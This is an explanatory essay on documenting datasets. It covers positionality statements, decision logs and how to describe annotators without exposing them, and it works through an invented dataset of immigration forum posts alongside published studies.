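Curators usually write the statement, but other people's positions also affect the labels. *How data workers shape datasets*, a 2025 study of image annotation, draws on interviews with freelance and outsourced annotators and observation of their work. The annotators' positions influenced their decisions, which led to social biases when clients' instructions did not address this influence. The study also found that the positions of a wider network of people influenced what clients expected. Curators can't write the annotators' statements for them, but they can explain how their own instructions and recruitment limited what annotators could express.

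In describing the team, a shared gap is often more informative than individual biographies. Superbloom's *Positionality worksheet* directs teams to consider individual and organisational positions together and look for gaps relevant to the project. For example, users of the invented dataset would learn more from "None of us has ever applied for a visa" than from four paragraphs about where the curators grew up. For very large teams, Karhulahti and colleagues suggest a survey with fixed answers instead of hundreds of separate statements.

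The statement should also cover the institution and the funder, which authors often neglect. Schroeder and colleagues found notably little reflection on what it might mean that authors worked in industry. If a forum company pays for the invented dataset because it wants a cheap automatic filter, that may explain why the dataset has only two categories. Users can often check who paid, and disclosing it doesn't reveal anyone's private life.

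A positionality statement does not need to list who did which task. Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026), in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, recommend considering a separate contribution statement for that. Their own positionality statement is a useful example of choosing relevant details. They say they are curious about how their field assigns credit, and that two of them have an interest in receiving credit because they are early in their careers. They do not list their demographic traits.

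### A weak and a strong statement

Suppose that four curators made the invented dataset. This is a weak statement they might publish:

> We are two women and two men. Three of us are white and one is Asian American. We are all university-educated and live in the United States. Our identities may have influenced this dataset.

This is a strong one:

> We are four university researchers in the United States. A company that runs online forums paid for this dataset and plans to train a moderation filter on it. The company wanted a yes-or-no label, so annotators had no "can't tell" option. None of us has applied for a visa. We first defined "harmful" as insulting or threatening, and told annotators that polite posts were harmless. Two people who had applied for visas reviewed our instructions and objected. We dropped the rule and widened the definition to include proposals to deny people basic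 services because of where they come from. We recruited annotators through a platform we had used before. It requires a US bank account, which probably kept out many recent immigrants. We did not correct for this. We rejected 31 applicants because they disagreed with us about at least one of ten test posts. We had chosen the posts before the review, and two were polite posts we had marked harmless. We readmitted the nine applicants who had failed only on those two. We all favour more open immigration rules. We worried that we would be too quick to call opposing views harmful, so we asked a colleague who favours stricter rules to label 100 posts. She disagreed with us on 14, and we rewrote two examples in the instructions.

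The first two sentences of the weak statement give the curators' gender and race but don't explain how these affected the labels. Readers have to guess, probably from stereotypes about what white people or women think of immigration. Glessmer (2025) objects to such lists for this reason, and proposes that people share the implications of who they are instead. The strong statement begins with the funder and connects it to the missing "can't tell" option, which gives users who find many posts with split votes one possible explanation.

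"University-educated" and "live in the United States" come closer to being useful, because both could affect how someone reads a post about American immigration. But the curators don't connect either fact to a decision. In the strong statement, they say what experience they lacked, what rule they wrote without it, who objected, and what they changed. A user can then find polite posts about denying people hospital treatment and check whether the labels fit the new definition.

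The weak statement ends with an admission that identity "may have influenced this dataset". This is true of any dataset, so the reader learns nothing about this one. In the strong statement's paragraph on politics, the curators instead predict an error in a particular direction and describe a test for it. The test is modest, since one colleague labelled 2% of the posts, but a sceptical user could repeat it with more people.

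The weak statement doesn't describe recruitment or exclusions. The strong one discloses the bank account rule, a problem the curators left unsolved. A user who plans to moderate a forum for recent immigrants may therefore decide to collect extra labels. The strong statement also has a weakness, since 22 applicants remain excluded for disagreeing with the curators about the other eight test posts. But readers can object to the test because the curators disclosed it.

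### Measuring position with Cambo and Gergle's framework

Even the strong statement depends partly on how well the curators know themselves. Cambo and Gergle offer a way to check this against the labels. They define "model positionality" as a machine-learning model's position in its social and cultural context, including the people who made it and the setting where others use it. They find that position by comparing the model's decisions with those of people doing the same task. They use "computational reflexivity" to mean computational methods that help data scientists examine such positions when there are too many annotators and labels to consider one by one. They intend these methods to supplement ordinary reflection.

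The framework is useful for a dataset statement because Cambo and Gergle treat a position as the result of many decisions by different people and the assumptions built into the learning algorithm. The curators of the invented dataset can so ask how their own position relates to that of their annotators, and whose judgements a model trained on the majority vote would reproduce.

Comparing annotators directly is difficult because they rarely label the same items. In the invented dataset, two of the 200 annotators would have only two or three posts in common on average. Cambo and Gergle solve this with an "annotator fingerprint". Software sorts the words in the whole collection into topics. The fingerprint is a table with a row for each topic and a column for each possible label. Each cell records how strongly the topic features in the items the annotator gave that label. Two people who have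 never seen the same post can therefore have similar fingerprints. Software then groups annotators with similar fingerprints, a step called position mining.

Cambo and Gergle tried position mining on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which 3,591 annotators had rated from very toxic to very healthy. Agreement among the annotators was low, at 0.45 on a scale where 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The method produced two main groups, of 1,730 and 900 annotators. The larger group was more likely to rate a comment as toxic when an editor swore or ridiculed someone while arguing for a better article. Cambo and Gergle suggest that its members may care more about decorum, but can't be certain.

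The two groups were much more distinct than groups based on demographic traits. They scored 0.37 on a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, while every demographic grouping scored below 0.02. The comparison favours the mined groups, because the software formed them from similar fingerprints. Even so, the near-zero demographic scores suggest that a user would have learned very little about how the annotators judged these comments from a list of their traits.

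Cambo then labelled 97 comments himself, chosen to range from those the groups agreed on to those they differed on most. He expected to be in the middle of the larger group, but his fingerprint was near its border with the smaller one. He traced this to comments in which an editor repeated someone else's profanity to complain about it. The curators of the invented dataset face the same difficulty with posts that quote an insult to condemn it. If Cambo had written a statement from introspection alone, he would have described his position slightly wrongly.

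Cambo also compared models with the annotators. The models that standard tests would have selected fell in an area of the map with few annotators, which may mean that the most common label for each comment represented nobody's view very well. Cambo warns against reading too much into this, because the mapping method involves chance and can distort distances. Changing a setting that controls how closely a model fits its training data also moved models between the groups, so a dataset statement can't describe the position of every model trained on the data.

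Cambo and Gergle suggest recording decisions based on such an analysis in a positionality statement for others who will use the model. For example, if one group of annotators consistently marked African-American English as toxic, data scientists might give that group's labels less weight and explain why. The curators of the invented dataset could each label 100 posts and report which annotators' labels most resembled their own. The result would be rough because each annotator gave only 125 labels, compared with an average of about 445 in the Wikipedia data. The curators would also need the individual labels, with an identifier for each annotator.

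### The case against positionality statements

In *Positionality and Its Problems*, Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023) argue that scholars should avoid positionality statements altogether. Their three objections are about statements in research articles and apply differently to a dataset, which other people may reuse for years in ways its makers never considered.

The first argument against positionality statements is that nobody can write a credible one, because people can't fully see how their position influences them and they write the statement from that same position. Jukka Savolainen, a sociologist, argued in UnHerd (2023) that if position clouds research, it must also cloud the statement. According to Glessmer's summary, he and his co-authors also contrast positionality statements with disclosures of financial conflicts of interest, which most journals require because they consider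 the financial motive too strong to leave to self-reflection.

Both premises are plausible, but they show only that a statement will be incomplete. Readers find limitations sections useful even though authors write them with the same blind spots. Karhulahti and colleagues accept that self-assessment will produce false alarms and omissions, as other research assumptions do. They add that readers can't fully verify reports of excluded data either.

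The objection is weaker still for a well-made dataset statement, because much of its content doesn't depend on the curators' introspection. In the strong invented statement, two reviewers found the problem with polite posts, and the bank account rule is a fact about the platform. The objection still applies to the shared assumptions that Harding warned about, because the curators would have no reason to mention them.

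Critics who consider positionality statements unnecessary accept that all researchers have biases, but argue that science corrects them collectively, through open competition between ideas under shared rules, whatever the researchers' backgrounds. Savolainen writes in UnHerd that all that matters is whether the best available data agree with a researcher's assumptions. He and his co-authors would rather improve the rules of that competition and insist on transparent, rigorous methods.

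This works less well when the disputed judgement is in the data. Suppose two companies test their filters on the invented dataset. The filter that better reproduces the curators' reading of "harmful" will score higher, even if that reading misses some harms. A rival dataset with a different definition could expose the problem, but somebody would have to pay for another 25,000 labels.

The objection is still partly right, because most of the strong statement is transparency about method. If the curators deleted "None of us has ever applied for a visa", readers would still learn about the reviewers' objection and the changed rule, but they would lose a clue about decisions that nobody recorded. A user who knew that the curators lacked this experience might check how the dataset handles posts about visa interviews or detention, where the curators may have missed something. Such clues would rarely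 matter for a dataset of car counts.

The third argument is that statements undermine impartiality. Scholars should judge a claim by the same criteria whoever makes it, and anonymous review helps by hiding the author. A positionality statement can reveal the author and allow reviewers to favour or penalise them. According to Glessmer's summary, authors may also have an incentive to emphasise or even invent identities that help them get published. Savolainen argues in UnHerd that the real purpose of many statements is to signal political loyalty. That may be true of some, but the curators' report that they rejected 31 applicants does not seem to signal any such loyalty.

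A dataset's makers can protect anonymous review by withholding identifying details until after acceptance. Glessmer reports that Mark Fathi Massoud, a scholar of law and society, asks why the statement should be published at all if reviewers can do without it. For datasets, a good reason is that later users have purposes the reviewers never assessed. But publication also extends the risk of prejudice beyond a single review decision, since strangers can trust or dismiss a dataset because of its makers' identities for as long as it circulates. Schroeder and colleagues share this worry about stereotypes, and it is a strong reason to disclose decisions and their causes instead of lists of traits.

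Karhulahti and colleagues also reject the idea that positionality statements require standpoint theory or postmodernism. A researcher who believes in objectivity and tries to falsify hypotheses can use one to expose assumptions to criticism. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026, *Theory & Psychology*) critiques the assumptions behind the practice, which it describes as authors disclosing personal characteristics thought to influence their work. That description fits the weak invented statement well but only a few sentences of the strong one.

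Other critics think the statements require too little. Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, argues that thin statements let scholars acknowledge their privilege and feel innocent without giving up any of that privilege. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, argue that confessions of privilege can reinforce the hierarchies they are supposed to expose. The curators of the invented dataset would partly answer Subramani by showing that they let the two reviewers change the definition. Their answer would be stronger if the reviewers had also had a say in whether to release the dataset.

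### What authors may leave out

Massoud (2022), in *The price of positionality*, argues that a positionality statement can strengthen research, but that women and ethnic minorities are the most likely to write one and that it makes them vulnerable. He describes a job interview in which a law professor questioned him about his immigration from Sudan, his childhood and his languages, and never asked about his research. He answered because he needed the job. He proposes that many more scholars disclose their positions, so that a small minority no longer bears the risk alone.

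If more people disclosed their positionality, each disclosure would be less conspicuous, but some people would still risk more than others. A citizen who mentions citizenship in a dataset about immigration risks almost nothing, while a colleague who mentions having once lived in the country illegally could face harassment or legal trouble. Neither can retract the statement once people have copied the dataset.

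Several researchers therefore want authors to decide what to reveal about themselves. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?*, a 2024 review of research on neurodiversity, says in its positionality section that neurodivergent researchers should not have to "out" themselves for the sake of transparency. More broadly, Sannon and Forte (2022) write in *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* that privacy violations can disproportionately harm marginalised people. Singh and colleagues want to leave the content to authors' discretion. Karhulahti and colleagues oppose making statements compulsory and reject the idea that authors must pick from a "shopping list" of group identities.

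Careful wording can protect people while preserving useful information. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* suggests reporting traits for the team as a whole, or using a general phrase about having "lived experience" of the subject. Reporting traits for the whole team does little to protect four named curators, because readers can easily guess who is meant. A safer option for the invented dataset would be "People with experience of the asylum system reviewed the instructions", which leaves open whether they belonged to the team.

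Curators have much less reason to withhold the funder's name, the intended use of the labels or the rule for rejecting applicants than to withhold details of their own identity. A conference that wants better statements could require the first three and leave the personal details optional.

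## Logging the judgement calls made while a dataset is built

When curators write a positionality statement at release, they can use only what they remember or have on file. By then they have settled most of the difficult questions, which soon stop looking difficult. In the invented dataset of immigration posts, the final instructions give one definition of "harmful" and do not mention that an earlier draft called polite posts harmless. If nobody had noted when that rule changed, the curators might not have realised that they chose the ten posts used to test applicants before the change, in which case the nine people they wrongly rejected would have stayed rejected.

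A decision log is a dated record of judgement calls, the alternatives considered, who objected and who decided. Curators write each entry when they make the decision, and add dated notes later instead of rewriting it. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, point out that documentation such as datasheets often omits the decisions and trade-offs made before and during collection. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to read the datasheet questions in advance, but doing so does not record the reasons for later changes.

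*The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes how the organisers of World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food from around the world, kept something close to a log. They discussed community feedback in a shared document while building their collection system, and nine of them also wrote structured reflections four months after collection ended. Doing both makes sense because people forget their early doubts and often see patterns only after the work is over.

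### Why image-labelling companies document so little

*Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of what stops people keeping such records. In 2019 the researchers spent several weeks at each of two companies that label images for clients. The one in Buenos Aires had about 200 data workers, employed young people from slums and paid the minimum wage. The one in Sofia worked with refugees from the Middle East. It had three salaried employees and about 60 contractors, whom it paid by the picture or annotation. The researchers also held 30 interviews, 16 with workers and managers at the two companies and 14 with people they treated as experts, including managers at other labelling companies and six computer vision practitioners.

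They identified four issues that hinder documentation:

- Several organisations make a dataset together, with unequal power. A client ordered pictures of faces in five ethnic categories from the Sofia company. Its founder found it "very debatable" that five could cover the world, but nobody negotiated the categories. An intern there said more open documentation would come if customers demanded it, and that she had never heard of one doing so.
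- Organisations keep records for different purposes. A manager in Kenya kept a "lessons learned" folder for future projects, while the Sofia founder used written agreements to stop clients adding requirements. In Buenos Aires, a checker recorded who had made each mistake, even if the team fixed it before the client noticed.
- People see documentation as a burden. An engineer in Barcelona said it was not a task in his schedule, so he could do it only by missing deadlines. The computer vision companies seemed the least inclined to document their work.
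- Records are hard to find and understand. Staff in Buenos Aires wrote the same objectives in three documents and lost other information because nobody knew where to look. In Sofia, the founder heard complaints that workers, many of whom did not speak good English, weren't reading the training documents.

Miceli and colleagues argue that better forms will not solve this, because people don't write down what seems obvious to them. They draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who traced researchers' hidden assumptions to their social position, their discipline, and the belief that they observe society from outside. For example, a refugee paid per image may be unable to question an instruction. An engineer may treat race as a fixed, visible category because their field does. Anyone who talks of "raw data" overlooks the people who produced it.

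For this reason, Miceli and colleagues want reflexivity to be collective and to cover the relations between requesters, managers and annotators. In the invented dataset, the annotators could not discover through introspection why they had no "can't tell" option, because the forum company had ruled it out before they were hired. Miceli and colleagues compared six earlier documentation schemes and found that only one covered working hierarchies and only one covered the reasons for the label categories.

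The study is good evidence about obstacles, although the researchers made most of their observations while studying a different question and warn against generalising from these companies. They proposed collective reflexivity but did not test it, so the study does not show whether it would produce better records.

### Data workers' part in the record

Annotators see hundreds of cases that the people who wrote the instructions never imagined, but their observations seldom reach the documentation. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang found that when people interpreted images, the judgements of managers and especially requesters went unquestioned. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) adds that requesters often have naive or unchallenged ideas of who workers are and what they can do, and that they improvise qualification tests that don't respect workers'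 expertise.

According to *How data workers shape datasets*, clients often expect these workers to be as fast and objective as a computer. Workers' positions influence both the images they collect and the labels they give. The paper proposes "positional (il)legibility", an approach that accepts that people classify from a position instead of trying to remove that position. A log can help by recording what the instructions assume about annotators and where annotators interpret the instructions differently.

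*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) analyses 210 such instruction texts and interviews with managers and requesters, covering three platforms operating in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. Miceli and Posada argue that an arrangement of language, practices and power, which they call a dispositif after Michel Foucault, determines which realities a dataset can reflect and which it erases. Curators should therefore keep every version of the instructions in the log, along with annotators' questions and the answers. In another 2022 paper, quoted in McMillan-Major's *Language Dataset Documentation Design* (2023), Miceli and colleagues say that documentation should examine "decision-making hierarchies within and among organizations" and not only look for the source of bias.

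Data workers can also help decide what the record should cover. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports on a seven-month project by ACMU, an organisation of African data workers, and the data-rights group PersonalData.IO. The two groups met online every week, first to map the companies involved, using members' knowledge, and then to write a questionnaire. They adjusted its wage brackets to local salaries, which outsiders might have got wrong. The project documented an industry rather than a single dataset, but curators could borrow the method.

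Seven months of meetings would be excessive for 5,000 forum posts. The curators of the invented dataset could instead pay ten annotators for an hour each to explain where the instructions didn't fit the posts, and record their answers in the log. *Documentation & accountability*, from the research institute DAIR, recommends treating data workers as knowledgeable builders of AI systems, and this would be a modest step towards that.

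### The compromises curators remember

Curators work under constraints, and users can easily mistake a compromise for what the curators thought was best. Between November 2023 and March 2024, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset that was meant to be fair. The curators accepted that their own perspectives influenced their decisions, but found the effect on the dataset hard to assess. One spoke of "stuff we swim in" without noticing it.

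The curators found it easier to describe what they had given up. Some used two gender categories because the medical records had only two, though they thought this erased many people. One curator wanted more languages but had training data only for Spanish and Arabic. Not everyone on that team was fluent in Spanish, so they left wording decisions to their translators. Someone who downloads these datasets sees two genders or two languages and can't tell whether the curators thought that was enough.

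Zhao and colleagues recommend that curators report both the collection they would ideally have made and the one they made. They also suggest borrowing pre-registration from the social sciences, where researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before a study begins. A pre-registered plan would make a good first entry in a log, because curators could use later entries to explain each departure from it.

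These interviews probably overstate how much most curators reflect. The researchers looked for people who already cared about fairness, and most of the 30 worked at universities. As Scheuerman and colleagues observed, machine learning has no documented culture of reflexivity about values. The interviews also depend on memory, so they leave out compromises that curators had forgotten or never noticed.

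### Noticing a judgement while making it

Curators can log a judgement call only if they realise they are making one. *Reflexive Data Curation* (Arzberger, Lupetti and Giaccardi, 2024) describes how Arzberger, a designer, used AI to catch her own assumptions while designing three toys meant to blur the distinction between "boys'" and "girls'" toys. For the first toy, she quickly sorted pictures of toys, tools, art and buildings into "masculine" and "feminine". She then trained an image classifier on her choices and ran it on her sketches.

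She was surprised at how readily she had given buildings a gender. She also used red to make one design more feminine, then realised she might have used the same colour on a car to signal masculinity. She annotated each step on an online whiteboard and later reviewed the process with her co-authors. They call these two stages reflection-in-action and reflection-on-action, terms from the philosopher Donald Schön.

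Arzberger and colleagues draw three tactics from the work. Autoconfrontation means examining one's own judgements as a model reproduces them. A change of perspective means attending to how one looks at something instead of what one sees. A clash of expectations means treating a surprising output as a reason to rethink. Each curator of the invented dataset could try autoconfrontation by quickly labelling 100 posts and training a simple classifier on those labels. If one curator's classifier marked almost any post containing "illegal" as harmful, the team could discuss and log that pattern.

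This was one designer's introspection, and Arzberger and colleagues admit that an ordinary design process might have led to similar toys. The classifier had also been pre-trained by others, so its results mixed their associations with the designer's. The researchers reply that it doesn't matter what prompts the reflection. That is reasonable for a design exercise, but curators shouldn't log an association as a colleague's own based only on a classifier's output.

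### Talking to communities before collection

Some of the most important decisions, including whether to collect data at all, come before there is anything to label. McMillan-Major's C3DAR toolkit helps language communities and researchers discuss these decisions together. She developed it by analysing ethical guidelines and licences, many written by Indigenous and deaf communities, and combining what she learned with data statements and parts of datasheets. The team drafts the toolkit's 17 sections as it makes decisions and updates them as the project develops.

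The toolkit prompts the partners to discuss who will benefit, who will own the data and whether anyone may sell products based on it. The community decides whether consent should be individual or collective. The partners also agree in advance how to mediate disagreements, so anyone who disagrees has a way to object while the work can still be changed.

McMillan-Major illustrates the toolkit with invented scenarios. In one, a developer and a linguist plan a dataset of American Sign Language for a kitchen app. They decide the privacy risk is too great and let users train the app on their own signing instead. A datasheet could not record this choice, because there would be no dataset for it to describe. In another scenario, a university automates the form to save time. The researcher wants to start at once, the community wants several more weeks of discussion, and the partnership collapses.

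McMillan-Major planned a test with real communities but had not yet carried it out. She acknowledges that the toolkit's length could discourage researchers from collaborating, and that some might discuss good practice to win consent and then ignore it. Immigrants who use online forums have no single body to represent them, so the curators of the invented dataset would have to choose whom to consult and log their reasons. If they had consulted people with experience of the visa system before drafting the instructions, they might never have written the rule about polite posts.

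### What to put in an entry

A log entry needs enough detail for a stranger to understand the choice and disagree with it. A workable set of fields is:

- the date, and which part of the dataset or instructions the decision affects;
- the question, and what prompted it;
- the options considered, including what the team would have done with more time or money;
- the decision and the reasons for it;
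- who took part and who had the final say, by role;
- any objection, in the objector's own words if they agree;
- what the team doesn't know, and when it will look at the decision again.

Here is an entry that the curators of the invented dataset might have written about their disputed definition:

> Entry 14, 3 March. Affects: instructions, draft 2.
>
> Question: Can a polite post be harmful? Under draft 1, it could not. Both outside reviewers, who have applied for visas, objected.
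>
> Options: (a) Keep the rule. (b) Drop it and let annotators judge. (c) Drop it and count proposals to deny people basic services because of where they come from. (d) Add a third label for policy proposals.
>
> Decision: (c). With (b), each annotator would have used their own definition. The company refused (d) because its filter accepts only yes or no.
>
> Decided by: the four curators, three to one.
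>
> Dissent, curator D: "Who gets free hospital care is an ordinary political question, and we are about to call one side of it harmful. I wanted the third label."
>
> Not known: how many posts this affects. We chose the applicants' test posts under draft 1 and need to check them.
>
> Review: after the first 500 posts.

Curator D favours more open immigration rules, as the other three do, so nobody could have predicted this objection from the team's positionality statement. A user who shares D's concern can look for posts about public services and relabel them. The entry also shows that the company needed a yes or no, which ruled out a compromise that might have satisfied everyone.

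The next entry is about posts that never reached the annotators:

> **Entry 22, 19 March (affects which posts we include).** Our quality filter rejected 1,140 posts as poor English. We read 200 of them and found that 38 were clear, fluent posts in African-American English. We considered restoring the posts in this dialect and labelling them like the rest, restoring them and recruiting annotators who use the dialect, or leaving them out. We preferred to recruit annotators, but that needed three more weeks, and the company's project manager would not move the delivery date. The project manager decided to leave the posts out, because none of us uses the dialect and we feared that annotators who don't know it would mark ordinary phrases as harmful. Curator A disagreed: "People on these forums write this way, and the company's filter will judge their posts whether we include them or not." We don't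 know how a model trained on this dataset will treat the dialect, so users should test this before moderating real posts. We will review the decision if the company pays for a second batch.

If the sample was typical, the filter removed about 217 such posts. Users could not discover this by inspecting the release, because it doesn't contain the removed posts. One of the curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed reported a real case of this problem, in which quality filters had removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular. The fear behind the decision is also reasonable. *Advancing Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, gave disproportionately high scores to tweets with features of African-American English.

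### How logs fail

Confidentiality can keep the most important entries out of the published log. The founder in Sofia told Miceli and colleagues that she struggled to preserve know-how from one project to the next without revealing clients' secrets. Some curators in Zhao and colleagues' study could not learn who their annotators were or exactly what they earned, because the companies supplying the labour kept this confidential. Zhao and colleagues advise curators to negotiate transparency clauses into their contracts with these companies. If a client insists on secrecy, the curators can publish the entry without the reason and note that the client withheld it.

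Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. An analyst at the Buenos Aires company gave the example of a client who buys 80 hours of work on a short project, 20 of which would go to documentation. A selective log should take much less time. Forty entries at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, while 25,000 labels at 30 seconds each would take about 208. Curators can limit the number of entries by logging only choices that a reasonable colleague might have made differently and that could change the posts or their labels. A dataset of car counts might need three or four entries.

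Busy teams may also leave the log until the end and write it from memory. Such a log has the weaknesses of a statement written late but looks more reliable because each entry has a date. A possible sign of this is that every decision has one neat reason and nobody ever changed their mind. Software that stamps each entry with the time it was saved makes backdating harder, and honest curators can label late entries. A legal requirement to keep a log might not help much, since Miceli and colleagues warn that companies could treat mandatory documentation as mere paperwork.

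The hardest problem is that people can be afraid to record dissent. A worker in Buenos Aires who knew the company logged every mistake by name had little reason to volunteer doubts in writing. Even professionals with secure jobs may hesitate when an objection would cost money. Cunningham and colleagues surveyed US language-data practitioners, who described persistent tension between commercial goals and fairness. An empty dissent field can therefore mean either that everyone agreed or that those who disagreed were afraid to say so.

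Managers can lower the risk by keeping the log separate from performance records and having someone outside the chain of command collect anonymous objections. They can also ask everyone for the best argument against a decision, so that no one stands out for giving one. Anonymity offers little protection in a team of four because colleagues will guess who wrote what. In that case, the entry should at least list who was present and who paid them, so that readers can judge how freely anyone could have objected.

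## Describing the annotators without exposing them

A curator who objects anonymously in a decision log is easy to identify if the team is small. Annotators face a similar risk, because the more detail a dataset's documentation includes about them, the easier they are to identify. Curators have to decide what to ask annotators, whose categories to use, and whether to publish the answers for each person or only as totals. They also need to know how much users would learn from the answers, since that determines how much exposure is worth risking.

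### Recruitment, pay and instructions

Some of the most useful information about annotators, such as the rules for recruiting them, can be reported without exposing anyone. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that the pool of annotators influences which views a dataset captures, and the recruitment rules determine who is in that pool.

*A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) describes its recruitment in unusual detail. The researchers asked 1,645 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of three faces looked least like the other two, and collected 638,180 judgements. Annotators needed at least 100 completed tasks, a 95% approval rate and two correct answers out of three in an English test. They earned $15 an hour even if their work failed the quality checks, so they had less reason to guess what the researchers wanted. The documentation also gives the exact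 rules for excluding annotators, including one that removed anyone who made more than a quarter of their judgements in under 0.8 seconds.

Annotators had instructions to ignore facial expressions. But a model trained on their judgements learned to separate smiling faces from neutral ones, so some annotators evidently paid attention to expressions anyway. Users need to know the instructions and how far annotators followed them.

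A small project can cover all this in a paragraph. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) describes three annotators, all Polish psychology students working as unpaid interns. They knew their ratings were for a research paper but didn't know its hypothesis. They had a written handbook and practised on 20 items excluded from the analysis. Anyone in their department could probably name the three, so adding their religion or politics would have exposed them.

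### Which attributes to collect, and in whose categories

Curators can ask annotators about demographics, language, relevant experience and attitudes, but they should be able to say what a user would do with each answer. In the invented dataset of immigration posts, an annotator's first language may affect whether they notice sarcasm, and someone who has applied for a visa may recognise a threat that others miss. An annotator's religion might matter for posts about Muslims, but publishing it is much riskier. The question about affected communities in CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues, is a good starting point.

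The categories need as much thought as the questions. "Are you an immigrant?" could confuse a student on a temporary visa or someone who arrived at age two. "Were you born in another country?" and "Have you ever applied for a visa?" are easier to answer and to interpret. Free-text answers let people describe themselves in their own words, but the curators then have to sort the answers and log those judgements too.

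Fixed categories make datasets easier to compare. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets whose only shared attributes were gender, age, race and education, and had to convert even these to a common scheme.

Annotators can also make mistakes when describing themselves. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset of online comments, collected by Deepak Kumar and others, that recorded annotators' attributes again with every label. Some annotators had given conflicting answers, such as two different age groups. The researchers could not tell whether a change in age group reflected a birthday or an error, so they used each person's most frequent answer and treated ties as "prefer not to say". Curators can avoid most of these problems by asking once, recording the date and letting annotators correct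 their answers.

### What group membership tells a user

Several studies have found that annotators from different groups label differently. Orlikowski and colleagues cite Goyal and others (2022), who found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators did, but also Biester and others (2022), who found no significant difference between genders on four language tasks. The differences seem to be largest when the material is about the annotator's own group, which is a good reason to ask annotators about migration when a dataset is about immigration.

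In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) studied material similar to the invented dataset's. In four surveys, 5,575 American adults gave about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images, most of them about immigration. To test whether group differences were stable, she randomly split each group in half and calculated the gap between groups on each image twice. The gaps between Democrats and Republicans were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two results, but those between age groups (0.27) and between men and women (0.20) were mostly noise.

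The gender gap also changed direction with the topic. Women gave the higher ratings on 76% of the gun images and men on 78% of the LGBTQ+ images. A user who adjusted every rating on the assumption that one gender was always more favourable would make many of the ratings worse.

Sirotkina had a median of about 65 raters per image, while the invented dataset has five annotators per post. If 30 of its 200 annotators are immigrants and software assigned the posts at random, about 2,200 of the 5,000 posts would have no label from an immigrant. Users could compare how often immigrants and others chose "harmful" across the whole dataset, but they could not measure that difference on a single post.

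### The ecological fallacy

Even a real difference between groups is weak evidence about any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose all 200 annotators in the invented dataset label the same post. Of the 30 immigrants, 18 call it harmful (60%) and 12 do not. Of the other 170 annotators, 68 call it harmful (40%).

A user who assumes that every immigrant called the post harmful will be wrong about 12 of the 30. Guessing "harmful" for every immigrant and "not harmful" for everyone else would be right for 120 of the 200 annotators, or 60%. Guessing "not harmful" for everyone would be right for 114, or 57%. Knowing who is an immigrant therefore improves accuracy by only three percentage points, even though the groups differ by 20.

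Totals can even mislead users about which group is stricter. Suppose one batch of posts had 20 immigrants among its 100 annotators and 45% "harmful" labels, while another had 10 among 100 and 40%. Immigrants could have chosen "harmful" less often than other annotators in both batches if the first batch contained nastier posts, even though the totals make them seem stricter.

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps predict individual annotators' labels. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, with a separate component for each annotator. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they shuffled annotators between groups at random.

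The real groups did not significantly improve the predictions. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without gender groups, 62.3 with the real ones and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. But the model had already learned from about 17 of each person's labels, so the experiment shows only that group membership added little to what those labels provided. Group membership could still help a user who knows nothing else about an annotator.

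In a 2025 study, Orlikowski and colleagues also tested this by training a language model, Llama 3 8B, on labels from five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, giving the model their four attributes improved its predictions a little, and giving it their identifier improved them much more. For new annotators, the attributes made almost no difference.

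The attributes improved predictions mainly for annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, because the model could use that combination to identify them. The combinations most useful for prediction were therefore also the most dangerous to publish. The model may also have missed subtler group patterns, since each dataset had only 104 to 1,481 annotators.

### Attitudes, experience and past judgements

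In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) got a more encouraging result from the same comments. Their model predicted how offensive each annotator would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4, with an average error of 0.88 points when it used the text alone. Adding either the annotators' demographics or their answers about their online habits and views on toxic content reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69.

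Part of this improvement may come from the model recognising individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, and the researchers split the data by comment, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. But a model with only three facts about each annotator also reached 0.79: their race, which kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. An average of 31 annotators shared each combination of these answers, although the number varied enormously, so recognition is a less likely explanation here. This is a good reason for curators to ask a few relevant questions instead of many personal ones.

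*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of personal information. The data came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. It contained about 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters, who had also written millions of other comments there. The researchers used phrases such as "I think" or "I work as" to sort the other comments into four types of disclosure, and gave a model up to five comments of one type by each person.

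| Information about the commenter | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Relationships | 56.0 |
| Experiences, including work and hobbies | 56.1 |
| Attitudes | 57.4 |
| Demographics and other identity statements | 58.6 |
| Five past comments most similar to the dispute | 62.6 |

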